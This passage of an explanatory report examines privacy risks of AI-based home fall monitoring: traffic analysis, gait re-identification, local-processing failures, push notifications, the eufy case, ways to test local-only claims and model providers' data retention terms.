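The 4 counts her possible first states, C(1439, 20) counts the ways to choose the 20 moments of change, and each change leads to one of three other states. The resulting 182 bits fit into 23 bytes and include when she went to bed, how often she got up for the bathroom and how long the home was empty. A few weeks of these records would show a doctor that her nights are getting worse, but would also show a burglar when the home is usually empty.

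The most damaging information may take up even less data. Whether someone has dementia is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes up at most one bit. The residents in Prescott Valley who turned down Stanford's cameras were worried about that answer, and a system that sent only a weekly yes or no on whether they were declining would still have confirmed their fear.

Outsiders can also combine a message with what they already know. For example, "Person entered, 9:02" does not name anyone, but someone with the care agency's rota can use it to work out that a particular care worker arrived two minutes late.

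### When the timing gives it away

Many systems save power and data by sending a message only when something happens. Encryption hides the message's content, but the internet provider, or anyone else who can observe the connection, can still see when it was sent.

Suppose a sensor sends the single word "movement" whenever somebody moves. The word is always the same, so only the timing of the messages carries information. Each of the day's 1,440 minutes either contains a message or does not, and that pattern can carry up to 1,440 bits. Even one message a day, sent when the woman first gets up, carries up to log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits about that time. Applying the inequality correctly requires Y to include the time and length of every message as well as its text.

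A fixed schedule avoids this leak. If the hub sends one encrypted message of equal length every minute, an observer sees the same traffic whether the woman is asleep, out or on the floor. The recipient still learns her state, but the internet provider does not. However, the hub may take up to a minute to report a fall. Sending every five seconds would shorten the wait but require 17,280 messages a day. Sentences from a language model vary in length, so the hub would also have to pad them to a common size.

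A phone call to the daughter or an ambulance would break the pattern anyway. That hardly matters in a real emergency, so a designer could reasonably hide the daily routine but not the alarm.

### Sensors that capture less

The methods described so far capture the full scene with a camera or microphone, then use software to remove detail. A sensor that never captures that detail gives stronger protection, because neither a software fault nor an intruder can expose it.

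Depth cameras capture the shape of the body, the layout of the room and whether someone is standing, sitting or lying down, but not skin, printed text or photographs on the wall. The Kria detector gets only part of this privacy benefit because it first uses a colour camera to find the person. A fault or a changed setting could make it save the colour frames. A detector that found people using depth frames alone could omit the colour camera.

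The thermal camera in Junca and Junca's prototype records heat at a resolution too low to show a face, but low resolution can also make it harder for a cloud model to recognise a fall. The camera works in the dark, so it can still reveal when a resident goes to bed, how restless they are and whether there are two warm shapes under the blanket.

The bathroom is where many people would least accept a camera. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used radar and floor vibration instead in *Edge-Efficient Two-Stream Multimodal Architecture for Non-Intrusive Bathroom Fall Detection*. They built a full-scale bathroom of 3.7 × 2.5 metres, mounted a small radar high on the wall and fixed a vibration sensor to the shower platform. The radar tracks the body as it falls, and the vibration sensor detects the impact. Both send their readings over Wi-Fi to a Raspberry Pi 4B, which classifies overlapping 2.56-second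 windows in 15.8 milliseconds each.

Combining the sensors mainly reduced false alarms. With radar alone, the system recognised 89.5% of the windows that contained a fall, but about a quarter of the windows it flagged contained no fall. With both sensors, it recognised 88.0%, and about one in twenty flagged windows was a false alarm. The share of fall windows recognised was lowest, at 64.4%, in sessions where someone also dropped a heavy object, in this case a mop.

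The headline accuracy of 96.1% needs more caution. In their breakdown by scenario, Wang and colleagues report that the system correctly classified 86.1% of fall windows and 89.7% of non-fall windows. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of these two rates, so they would put it below 90%. At least one of the numbers must therefore be wrong or measured in some other way. The falls were also deliberate, and the whole dataset covers little more than three hours.

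A radar and a vibration sensor register when someone enters the bathroom, how long she stays and how she moves, though they cannot show nakedness. The test sessions included walking upright, walking bent over and walking with a hand on the wall. Someone with access to the readings could try to tell these apart, and a change over a few months from walking upright to walking with a hand on the wall would be a sign of frailty.

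Apple may be planning a similar consumer product, though it has not announced one. Barr (2026), in *Apple’s Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test*, relays a claim by the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the company is working on home sensors shaped like a lip balm. They would capture a scene at very low resolution and frame rate, and AI would interpret it without recording video. On 13 October 2026, less than two weeks later, Apple launched home devices including cameras, thermostats, temperature sensors and a door lock, all designed to work with its new HomeView hub, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Apple Home Collection' With Cameras, Lock, Thermostats and More* (2026). Gurman is still the only source for the low-resolution sensors.

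According to AppleInsider's *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage* (2026), the device would describe what is going on at home without giving users or hackers any footage to watch. If the report is right, the sensors would help with a weakness that local processing usually leaves. A stranger who had the daughter's password could not watch her mother undress, though he could still read that her mother was home alone.

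### Recognising people by how they move

A stick figure can reveal who someone is, because people differ in limb length and in the way they walk. Vendors sometimes treat it as anonymous because it has no face, but researchers have been using these traits to identify people for years. *Affinity Contrastive Learning for Skeleton-based Human Activity Understanding* (2026) describes identification from skeleton data as a key subfield of biometrics.

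*MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best current results in identifying people by their walk. The system reduces each frame of a walking person to 184 numbers that describe how the body and hands are bent, then compares the sequence with stored sequences from known people. The usual measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match is the correct person.

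On the SUSTech1K test set, the system reached 67.8%, compared with 18.6% for a skeleton method from 2022 and 50.1% for one from 2024, so the technique is improving quickly. Changing clothes offers limited protection. On CCPG, a dataset designed around clothing changes, the system still identified 64.9% of people whose outfit was completely different.

Body outlines reveal more about a person's identity than poses do. The best outline-only method in the comparison reached 86.9% on SUSTech1K, and Duan and colleagues raised this to 90.6% by combining outlines with poses. Replacing the woman's image with a filled silhouette therefore hides her face but may leave her easier to identify than a stick figure would.

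The pose system's accuracy depends heavily on the conditions. It reached 97.2% for people walking normally in CASIA-B*, an older and easier dataset, but only 10.9% on CCGR-MINI, which mixes many complications. When the team trained it on CCPG and tested it on SUSTech1K without further training, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 13.7%. An outsider who obtained a few skeleton sequences would probably struggle to find out whose they were.

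A bedroom makes this difficult in some ways, because the woman may take only four or five steps, hold on to furniture or disappear behind the bed. The Kria's 15 joints also contain less information than the 184 numbers, which include the fingers. Duan and colleagues found that accuracy on SUSTech1K dropped from 67.8% to 59.8% without the hands.

In other ways, recognising people by gait is easier at home than in any of these tests. The system only has to tell apart the woman, her daughter, the care worker and perhaps a neighbour, and it sees them from the same angle for months. The vendor already knows the resident's name from the account, so gait matters more for identifying bystanders. A vendor that stored poses could work out which days the same care worker came, or whether the same man stayed overnight, without recording a face.

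A hub can prevent this by deleting the poses along with the frames and sending only the label. The vendor would then lose the record of how the woman's walk changed over the year, which a doctor would want when looking for early signs of frailty. The hub could instead compute her walking speed each day and send only that number, but it would first have to check that it was measuring the woman and not her visitor.

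## What stays exposed when processing is local

A vendor's promise that data are "processed locally" does not specify who can read the results, how long they are kept or where the alerts go. Even if the woman's hub deletes every frame and pose and keeps only a short daily log, that log is still on a disk in the hallway, her daughter's phone has to receive the alerts, and the vendor has to update the software.

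*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) lists six ways privacy can fail even when the model runs on the user's own device. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, write about AI built into phones and PCs, but their list also fits a hub that monitors a bedroom. The examples below apply the list to the 2 a.m. household.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
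| Access expansion | The software uses sources its task does not justify | To decide whom to ring, the hub reads the daughter's whole calendar |
| Context collapse | Information from one part of life turns up in another | A remark to the care worker about money appears in the daughter's summary |
| Inference amplification | The software produces a sensitive fact that no source stated | Night-time wandering and repeated questions become "possible dementia" |
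| Persistence and secondary use | Data outlast their purpose | The family uses last year's record of the fall in an argument about a care home |
| Actionable disclosure | The software acts on information it should have ignored | The hub finds a neighbour's number in an old message and sends him the clip |
| Governance drift | The rules change after someone has checked them | An update starts sending clips to a server |

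The hub could infer dementia or keep an old record with the broadband unplugged.

Chung and Badhe then read the public documentation of four systems. Apple's Foundation Models and Android's AICore let apps use a language model on the device. Microsoft Recall stores snapshots of a PC's screen and makes them searchable. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on servers that Apple designed so that the company cannot read the requests. They marked each system from 0 to 3 on how it limits the data it takes in, keeps contexts apart, handles stored data, controls actions and transfers, and accounts for changes. A promise in a policy earns at most 1, and a 3 requires tests showing that the control works. If the documents don't give enough information to decide, the mark is "undetermined".

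All four scored 1 for limiting data and 1 for keeping contexts apart. Their scores for actions and transfers were undetermined because the documents did not make clear whether users are properly notified of them.

The marks are not a ranking of the products. Recall and Private Cloud Compute received identical marks, although Recall builds an archive and Apple specifies that Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing after a one-off request. Chung and Badhe also ran no tests on the systems, so a low mark may only mean that a company published little. A second rater agreed on 19 of the 20 marks, but that rater was a Google colleague using a guide that one of the two had written. The one disputed mark was for AICore, a Google product, and they settled on "undetermined" instead of a 1. None of the four systems is a home monitor, so the list of failures is more useful for home monitoring than the marks.

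### The records on the hub

A hub that never stores video can still store a lot about a person. Chung and Badhe treat summaries, embeddings and inferred facts as private data in their own right, and count local users, administrators, repair staff and malware among the possible readers of that data. Someone who sends a faulty hub back to the vendor may also be sending a year of records of bathroom visits.

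A burglar who takes the hub can read whatever is on its disk unless the disk is encrypted. But a fall detector has to restart by itself after a power cut, when the only person at home may be asleep or unable to get up and enter a password. The hub therefore has to store its own key. A secure chip can make that key hard to extract, though the thief can still switch the hub on and try to log in.

Intruders can also reach the hub over the home network. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, recorded the wireless traffic of ordinary smart devices while someone installed them. Some devices opened a temporary, unencrypted Wi-Fi network for set-up, and their phone apps sent the household's Wi-Fi password across it in readable form. A neighbour listening at that moment could have joined the home network afterwards, and the hub would then depend on its own login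 for protection.

### Alerts and crash reports

When an app's server or a home hub sends a push notification to a phone, the message normally travels through Apple's or Google's servers. In a letter to the Attorney General, US senator Wyden (2023) wrote that the two companies learn which app received a notification, when, and on which phone and account, and that they sometimes also receive the text. He added that governments can secretly compel them to hand over this information.

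Apple has given governments data on thousands of push notifications, according to 404 Media's *Apple Gave Governments Data on Thousands of Push Notifications*. Requests came from the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel. One Israeli request covered nearly 700 notifications, but Apple did not provide data for it.

In Home Assistant, free software that people run on their own hub, the phone app talks directly to the hub except for notifications. According to Home Assistant's *How the app handles your data*, notifications pass unencrypted through Google's Firebase Cloud Messaging service, and Google could in principle read them. That would include an alert to a daughter such as "Fall, bedroom, 2:04 a.m." One version of the Android app avoids Google by keeping a direct connection to the hub. On an iPhone, opting out of Firebase stops notifications altogether, so the daughter would not get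 the alert.

Even developers who specialise in privacy get this wrong. In *The Medium is the Message*, Samarin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) examined 21 popular secure messaging apps for Android. Eleven leaked details such as user identifiers or names to Google's service, and four leaked the messages themselves. None of the apps' privacy disclosures specifically mentioned the leaked data.

A vendor can send a notification with no content and let the app fetch the details from the hub. Google or Apple would still see the time and the name of the app, and could infer from a fall-alarm app's notification at 2:04 a.m. that someone had probably fallen.

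The alert then stays on the phone. If the daughter saves the clip, her phone may copy it to a cloud backup, and deleting the original from the hub will not remove that copy. Chung and Badhe therefore include backups among the places to check after a deletion. Traces of push notifications can also remain on an Android phone after the owner removes a messaging app, according to *Android FCM Push Notification Artifacts* (Forensic Focus, 2026), an article by a company that specialises in recovering such traces.

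Information can also leave the home through telemetry, the technical data that a product sends its maker about how it is running. Home Assistant's main Android app sends crash reports to an outside company, Sentry, unless the user turns them off. The reports contain the phone model, the app version, details of the crash and a short trail of events before it, but exclude notification texts, passwords and screenshots. This design is fairly careful, and other vendors may collect more. A crash report that included a copy of the hub's working memory could contain a camera frame that the program was about to delete.

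### Fallback and updates

A small model sometimes fails because the device is too old, the model has not finished downloading or the request is of a kind it does not support. The developer decides in advance what happens next. Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* offers four settings:

- "Prefer on-device" tries the local model, and if that is unavailable or unsuitable, it logs an error on the device and sends the request to a cloud model.
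- "Only on-device" reports an error to the app and sends nothing.
- "Prefer in cloud" uses the cloud model when the device is online and the local one when it is offline.
- "Only in cloud" never uses the local model.

Google's introductory examples use "prefer on-device". The software labels each answer with where it was computed, but the daughter sees that label only if the app's developer chooses to show it.

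One argument for letting the hub send clips to a cloud server when the local model fails is that otherwise a possible fall at 2 a.m. would go unanalysed. The hub could instead send the resident's daughter a fixed message such as "possible fall, could not check". This would keep the footage at home but could wake her when nothing is wrong.

An update can permanently move processing from the device to the cloud. Some Amazon Echo speakers and displays used to let owners have their voice requests processed on the device. *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Amazon had emailed users in March 2025 to say the option would end on 28 March. The company wanted to add generative AI features that needed its servers. According to ChannelNews' *Amazon Discontinues Local Voice Processing for Echo Devices*, Amazon automatically switched people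 who had chosen "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" to "Don't Save Recordings". Their recordings would then be sent to Amazon's servers and deleted after processing.

Those owners had bought a device with a local option and had about two weeks to accept the option's removal or stop using Alexa. A family could face the same choice with a fall detector, which would be harder to stop using. Refusing all updates is a poor defence, because updates also repair security faults.

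### Relatives, carers and partners

Local processing does not limit what someone with a valid login can see. It can also make misuse harder to notice, because whoever administers the hub may also control its access log, and no vendor is watching for unusual activity.

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues studied accounts from survivors of partner abuse and found that abusers used thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass them (*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*). *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) reports that survivors in earlier research worried about shared accounts, viewable logs and remote access. A health monitor has all three, and its log of movements would help someone who wanted to control when another person left the house.

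It is hard to say how common this abuse is. The British charity Refuge recorded a 78% rise in referrals in a year, but the figure combines technology-facilitated and economic abuse. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* warns support workers not to assume a survivor is safe just because she is physically alone, and notes that many survivors struggle to recognise this kind of abuse.

Care workers have mixed feelings about cameras. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), home care workers describe clients' cruelty, racism and violence, and one recalls that the family did not believe them. A recording could have settled the matter, but a camera would also show a worker dozing off, and one participant feared that workers would become "slaves to the camera". UK domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) also saw some benefits, but one asked for a break area that the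 employer's devices could not cover without consent, and another objected to employers sharing footage.

The main privacy threat to these workers is their employer, who owns the hub. Separate logins with different permissions would help them more than processing the data locally. Li and colleagues note that data-sharing functions in monitoring systems are typically basic and do not offer views suited to each person's role in the care.

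### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer can work out a household's habits from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Researchers call this traffic analysis. Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster (2017) gave an early demonstration in *A Smart Home is No Castle*, using four consumer devices that all encrypted their traffic. They took the position of an internet provider, which can see all traffic entering and leaving the home but not what devices send each other inside it.

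In their method, the observer first groups the packets by the server they go to, then identifies the device from the domain names it looks up. For example, a bedside sleep monitor called Sense looked up names ending in "hello.is", its maker's domain. Finally, the observer plots the device's traffic in bytes per second. On one night the tester went to bed at 12:30 a.m., got up briefly at 6:30 and got up for the day at 9:15, and the monitor's traffic peaked at each of those times.

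The result for an indoor Nest camera is more relevant to local processing. In one mode, the camera checked for movement locally and sent a snapshot and an alert only when it detected some. Each detection caused a visible spike in network traffic, which shows that traffic can reveal the results of local analysis. The team simulated movement with a black square that changed position on a white screen, so the test conditions were simpler than those in a real bedroom.

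A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a home's traffic through one encrypted tunnel, gives partial protection. A follow-up from the same group, *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017), found that some common combinations of devices and habits leave the patterns visible. A VPN probably gives less protection to an older person with a hub and few other devices, because little other traffic hides the hub's messages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a later method, TrafficSpy, that statistically separates the mixed traffic to reveal habits.

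Apthorpe and colleagues' results are now nine years old, and the devices have changed. Roszeitis and colleagues recently tested what a curious neighbour with ordinary computing skills could learn. With the residents' consent, they placed three Raspberry Pis in the living room of a five-room flat and recorded its wireless traffic for three weeks. They discarded the encrypted contents and kept the timing, length and signal strength.

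That was enough to infer when the resident worked, moved towards the kitchen, went out and slept. When two guests stayed overnight, the team could see both phones arrive at the flat and later become inactive. One became active again at 4 a.m., and the team inferred that its owner had woken, although phones also send data while their owners sleep.

The resident's phone revealed the most. The team could not tell from simple packet counts whether bulbs and small sensors were active, although other researchers have done so with more elaborate methods. The team also recorded from inside the flat, and a wall between two apartments might weaken the signal more.

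A neighbour, unlike the internet provider, can see wireless traffic that never leaves the home. If the bedroom camera sends compressed video to the hallway hub by Wi-Fi, the amount of data usually rises when the picture changes, so the neighbour might notice the woman getting up even if the hub sends nothing to the internet. Connecting the camera to the hub by cable or running the model inside the camera would prevent this. Sending the hub's messages to the vendor on a fixed schedule would not, because it hides only the traffic that leaves the home.

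### Eufy's local cameras

All of these exposures can occur even when a vendor's claim of local processing is true. The claims about local storage and encryption from eufy, a brand of home cameras made by Anker, however, were wrong. Eufy had promised that customers' data would be stored locally and that footage "never leaves the safety of your home", according to TidBITS's *Eufy Home Security Cameras Caught Uploading Footage to the Cloud* (2022).

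On 21 November 2022, the security consultant Paul Moore publicly asked eufy why his doorbell was sending faces to the company's servers when it was set to local storage. *Eufy responds to allegations of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws* (Showers, 2022) reproduces his questions. Mozilla's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review* reports that Moore found thumbnails and facial recognition data going to Amazon servers rented by eufy, even with cloud storage switched off. The images remained accessible after he deleted the footage in the app.

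The Verge, a technology news site, then found that it could watch unencrypted live video from eufy cameras on the other side of the country, using an ordinary media player. Anker denied this at first. After The Verge threatened to publish a story about the questions Anker had not answered, the company admitted that its statements about encryption had been inaccurate, according to 9to5Mac's *Anker admits to lying about Eufy security camera encryption; describes future plans*. Anker said it had fixed the fault.

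After an investigation, New York's Attorney General reached a $450,000 settlement with three companies that distributed the cameras. According to the law firm Hunton, whose summary of the findings is narrower than some of the headlines, in some cases streams lacked end-to-end encryption and anyone with the right web address could watch without logging in. The thumbnails are more relevant to home health monitoring, because fall alerts may also include pictures.

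### Testing a local-only claim

Moore was a customer with technical skill, and others can repeat his kind of check. Apthorpe and colleagues turned a Raspberry Pi into a Wi-Fi access point, connected the devices to it and recorded every packet. Someone could test a fall detector the same way by staging a fall and comparing the traffic with that of a quiet hour.

Encryption usually hides what a device sends, but not how much. An 18-second clip at 2 Mbit/s is 4.5 MB, far more than any text alert, so an upload of that size after each staged fall would be strong evidence against a local-only claim. A small upload proves much less, because the same 18 seconds stored as joint positions, at the Kria detector's best speed, take up about 15 kilobytes, and a thumbnail or an embedding can be just as small. Any of these could pass for routine telemetry.

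A simpler test is to unplug the broadband, leave the home network running and stage another fall. If the speaker still plays "Are you okay?", the home contains a working detector. But a system on Google's "prefer in cloud" setting would also pass, because it uses its local model only when it is offline, and it would send every clip to the cloud again once reconnected. The tester therefore also needs to record traffic with the broadband on, and to keep recording after reconnecting it, in case the device saved uploads for later.

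Chung and Badhe also propose planting made-up facts. A tester might say in the bedroom that a green piano is arriving on Tuesday, delete the day's records, and then search for mentions of the piano in the app, summaries, exported files and backups. An outsider cannot search the vendor's servers this way.

Chung and Badhe warn that a test that finds no leak can give false assurance if the tester does not know which paths it covered, and they would call even 12 runs without a leak inconclusive. If a system leaked at random in one fall out of ten, the chance of seeing no leak in 12 staged falls would be 0.9¹² ≈ 28%. Leaks are often not random, because a system may send data to the cloud only when its local model fails, or send a crash report only after a crash. Repeating a fall that the system processes successfully would never trigger either.

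A device with its own mobile connection can send data without using the household's router, so a test that records the router's traffic will miss it. A software update can also make last month's test result out of date. Recording network traffic won't show that a former partner still has the password. The resident can find that out only from the list of users in the app, if her account lets her see it.

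## What a cloud-hosted language model pipeline exposes

A recording of the home's network traffic can show that a clip left the building, but not what happened to it afterwards. In the cloud version of the 2 a.m. fall, the hub sends 18 seconds of video and sound to the vendor. The vendor's software forwards them to another company's language model through an API, an interface that lets one company's programs send requests to another's. The "customer" in model providers' API terms is the vendor. The woman on the floor has no contract with the provider and cannot change the settings that determine how long it keeps the clip.

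The table follows the clip through an ordinary commercial service. From the gateway onwards, the limits are mostly promises.

| Step | Who can read the clip | For how long | What limits access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, real or false | Software on the hub | Seconds | Technical: the clip has not left the home |
| Upload | The hub and the receiving server | Seconds | Technical: encryption on the connection |
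| Gateway | Whoever runs the server that decrypts the request | Moments | Contract and staff access rules |
| Server memory | Anyone with full administrative access to the machine | While the model runs | Contract and staff access rules |
| Cache | The provider's software | Up to a day | Contract, sometimes with encryption under the provider's keys |
| Reply | The vendor, which receives a description of the clip | Until the vendor deletes it | The vendor's contract with the family |
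| Abuse log | Automated filters | Weeks | Contract |
| Human review | Authorised employees | Weeks to years | Contract and access controls |
| Training | Nobody directly, but a model may retain traces | Indefinitely | Contract |
| Deletion | Nobody, once every copy is gone | | Contract, which a court can override |

### How the clip becomes readable on a server

Most clips that a fall monitor uploads come from false triggers. If a bedroom monitor were triggered as often as Junca and Junca's prototype, it would produce about 235 clips a day, and on most days none of them would show a fall.

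Wake words reduce accidental uploads but do not eliminate them. Google acknowledges that its Gemini for Home voice assistant can mistake another sound for "Hey Google" and send what follows to Google's servers. After some requests, the microphone stays on briefly for a follow-up question and can pick up anyone in the room. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite an experiment in which an assistant that waited for the user's request activated one fifth as often as one that listened throughout. A fall detector cannot depend on a request, because the person who has fallen may be unconscious.

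The hub encrypts the clip with TLS, a protocol that protects data only in transit, so the receiving server decrypts the clip on arrival. That server may belong to yet another company. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that requests that have to stay in the United States or Europe are decrypted inside the chosen region. Cloudflare's machines therefore presumably handle the readable request briefly before OpenAI's do.

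Companies also encrypt data at rest, meaning files on a disk, but neither kind of encryption covers data in use. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt sits in memory as plaintext while a model processes it. Anyone with privileged access can read it there, as can the machine's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers. A provider can restrict privileged access to a few engineers and log what they do, which makes snooping riskier for employees but leaves the clip readable.

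End-to-end encryption would prevent the provider from seeing a clip, but it would also prevent the server from analysing it. A clip encrypted with a good ordinary cipher looks like random noise, so a model run on it would describe noise instead of the clip. Messaging apps can use end-to-end encryption because their servers only have to deliver messages, and a vendor can do the same with a clip that it only forwards to the daughter's phone. If the vendor wants its server to recognise a fall, it has to give the server the key, which makes the server one of the ends. Cohere, the company Kerner writes about, has begun to offer hardware that keeps memory encrypted against its own administrators, but ordinary model services do not have this protection.

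Providers keep some copies of the data after the model has processed a request. A language model converts each request into a large set of intermediate numbers, and providers cache these so they don't have to process a repeated instruction twice. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed the request. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models on the company's business cloud cache inputs, outputs and derived data in memory by default. Some of these models also write derived data to durable storage when the memory is full. Google deletes the data in both caches within 24 hours and lets the vendor turn off both kinds of caching. A fall detector sends the same instruction with every clip but never sends the same clip twice, so caching the footage has almost no benefit.

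### What the size of an encrypted reply gives away

A language model generates its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and many services send each one as soon as the model produces it. Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of the packets, and *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an observer can learn to recognise from these alone the topic of someone's question. An earlier attack reconstructed the reply itself from the lengths of individual tokens. Sending several tokens together makes those lengths harder to see, but the *Whisper Leak* method still worked against providers that do this.

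A fall detector is a fairly poor target because its answer is short and nobody needs to watch it appear word by word, so the vendor can request it all at once. If the vendor forwards the clip, an observer at the woman's internet provider never sees the model's stream. Someone watching the vendor's connection would see requests from many homes mixed together.

The daughter is easier to observe. If she asks a chatbot why her mother has started wandering at night, the reply streams over her own connection, and an observer could identify the topic, which she would want to keep private. Doing so requires a classifier trained to recognise that topic, so the risk comes more from a determined observer than a casual one.

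### What model providers keep from business customers

The terms a vendor gets depend on which provider and service it uses. The table compares the standard terms for OpenAI's API, the Anthropic API (from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*), and Google's models through either the Gemini API or Google Cloud. The Gemini API's retention period of 55 days comes from a February 2026 version of Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts for most Gemini models only if a filter flags them.

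| Service | Ordinary requests | Flagged content | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Only if the vendor opts in |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Only with permission |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Employees may review it | Not from abuse logs |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Caches of up to 24 hours | Prompts for up to 90 days | Only with permission |

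At 235 clips a day from a camera that runs continuously, a provider that keeps each clip for 30 days always holds about 7,000 clips of the same bedroom, or 35 hours of footage. If it kept them for 55 days, it would hold almost 13,000 clips, or 65 hours. The Gemini API terms list text prompts, additional context and outputs, and a video clip presumably counts as additional context.

Providers keep these logs to catch misuse. Automated filters scan them, and the Gemini API's filters check for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A bedroom camera records people undressing and care workers washing them. A filter might flag such a clip as sexually explicit, or flag a scuffle with a carer as violence. If so, the most intimate clips would be the most likely to reach an employee, and under its terms Anthropic could also keep them longer than other clips.

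Google's rules on human review differ by service and contract. For the Gemini API, Google may send a project to authorised staff if the project consistently shows suspicious activity. On Google Cloud, staff may assess flagged prompts from customers who accepted the standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. A start-up with a few hundred cameras is more likely to have accepted the online terms.

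Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes stricter controls for its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a filter has flagged something, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Ring had no comparable technical controls when its engineer was viewing footage from customers' bedrooms. But Anthropic built and operates the controls, so a vendor still has to trust Anthropic's account of them.

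Data retention also depends on how a vendor splits the work between services. OpenAI keeps no abuse log for its audio transcription service, so if a vendor used it to transcribe bedroom audio, OpenAI would store neither the audio nor the transcript. If the vendor then sent the transcript to an OpenAI language model for a summary, the standard terms would allow OpenAI to log it for up to 30 days.

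The vendor may be keeping a second set of logs without having decided to. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026 log ordinary content requests by default. These logs belong to the vendor and are separate from the ones Google keeps to detect abuse. The vendor can turn them off, or share them with Google to help improve Google's models. A provider's promise not to train on business data doesn't prevent the vendor from training its own fall detector on the same clips.

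### Zero retention and its exceptions

Providers offer some businesses zero data retention, under which they store neither the request nor the answer after replying. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this in terms of data at rest. The clip still passes through the server's memory as plaintext. Zero retention cuts the exposure from weeks to seconds, but someone with the right access could still read the clip during that time.

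OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention, which does not cover every feature. For example, OpenAI's storage for ongoing conversations keeps data until the vendor deletes it. A vendor that used this feature to give its monitor a memory of previous days would be storing data from those days with OpenAI, even with zero retention switched on.

Another exception covers images that a filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report such material, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps flagged images for manual review whatever the customer's settings. Filters make mistakes, so a reviewer could see an innocent picture of a visiting grandchild in the bath. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models after written notice. In cases of severe risk, it may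 then store flagged content and have people review it.

Anthropic went further in June 2026 and stopped offering zero retention as standard with its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and for the Mythos models, including when a customer reaches them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company says some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden question. Older Claude models remain available with zero retention to eligible customers. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change. Those companies could send sensitive work elsewhere, but a family might never learn that its vendor had accepted the new terms.

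Some businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for their own internal applications, and a monitoring service for families may not qualify as an internal application. Anthropic does let certain products built on Claude pass the option on to their business customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both now trying to detect misuse while protecting privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Under zero retention, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls, automated systems search it for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff receive only a short signal about the type of risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the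 customer's own staff review warnings.

For a bank, this keeps the data with the organisation that owns them. In home monitoring, the model provider's customer is the vendor, so the clips would be stored in the vendor's cloud account instead of the model provider's. This would protect the woman from the model provider's employees but not from the vendor's. Automated monitoring also requires software that can decrypt the clips wherever they are stored.

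Zero retention on Google Cloud depends mostly on the vendor's settings. The vendor has to turn off caching, leave request logging off and, if it uses the Interactions API, turn off the storage of exchanges, which is on by default. It also has to avoid certain add-ons. If the monitor used Google Maps to help the model find the nearest hospital, Google would keep the prompt, its context and the answer for 30 days, and the vendor could not prevent this.

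Google Cloud also resells OpenAI's models, but an approval a vendor got directly from OpenAI does not apply there. Unless the vendor gets a new approval, Google logs prompts, files and responses for up to 30 days. A May 2026 version of Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* permits storage for up to 60 days, so a vendor telling families how long a clip might be kept should give the longer figure.

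### When a relative asks a chatbot

The vendor's privacy settings don't protect a clip once a resident's daughter saves it from her app and uploads it to an ordinary chatbot to ask whether her mother hit her head. The provider's consumer terms then apply, and these often allow much longer storage.

In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to delete a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and users could choose in the settings whether OpenAI trained on their chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for deleted Claude conversations, but if users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep the data for up to five years in a form meant not to identify them. Anthropic introduced this period in 2025 and told existing users that after 8 October they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. Users who later change their minds can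 stop future training on their chats, but they cannot remove the chats from models Anthropic has already trained.

Google keeps chats with its Gemini apps for 18 months by default, or for 72 hours if the user switches off the "Keep activity" setting. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of chats to improve the service. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. It disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to contractors. This protects her identity better in a typed question than in a video of the mother's bedroom, which still shows the mother's face and may include the daughter's voice.

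The daughter can read these terms before uploading anything, but her mother and the care worker in the background may not know about the upload.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

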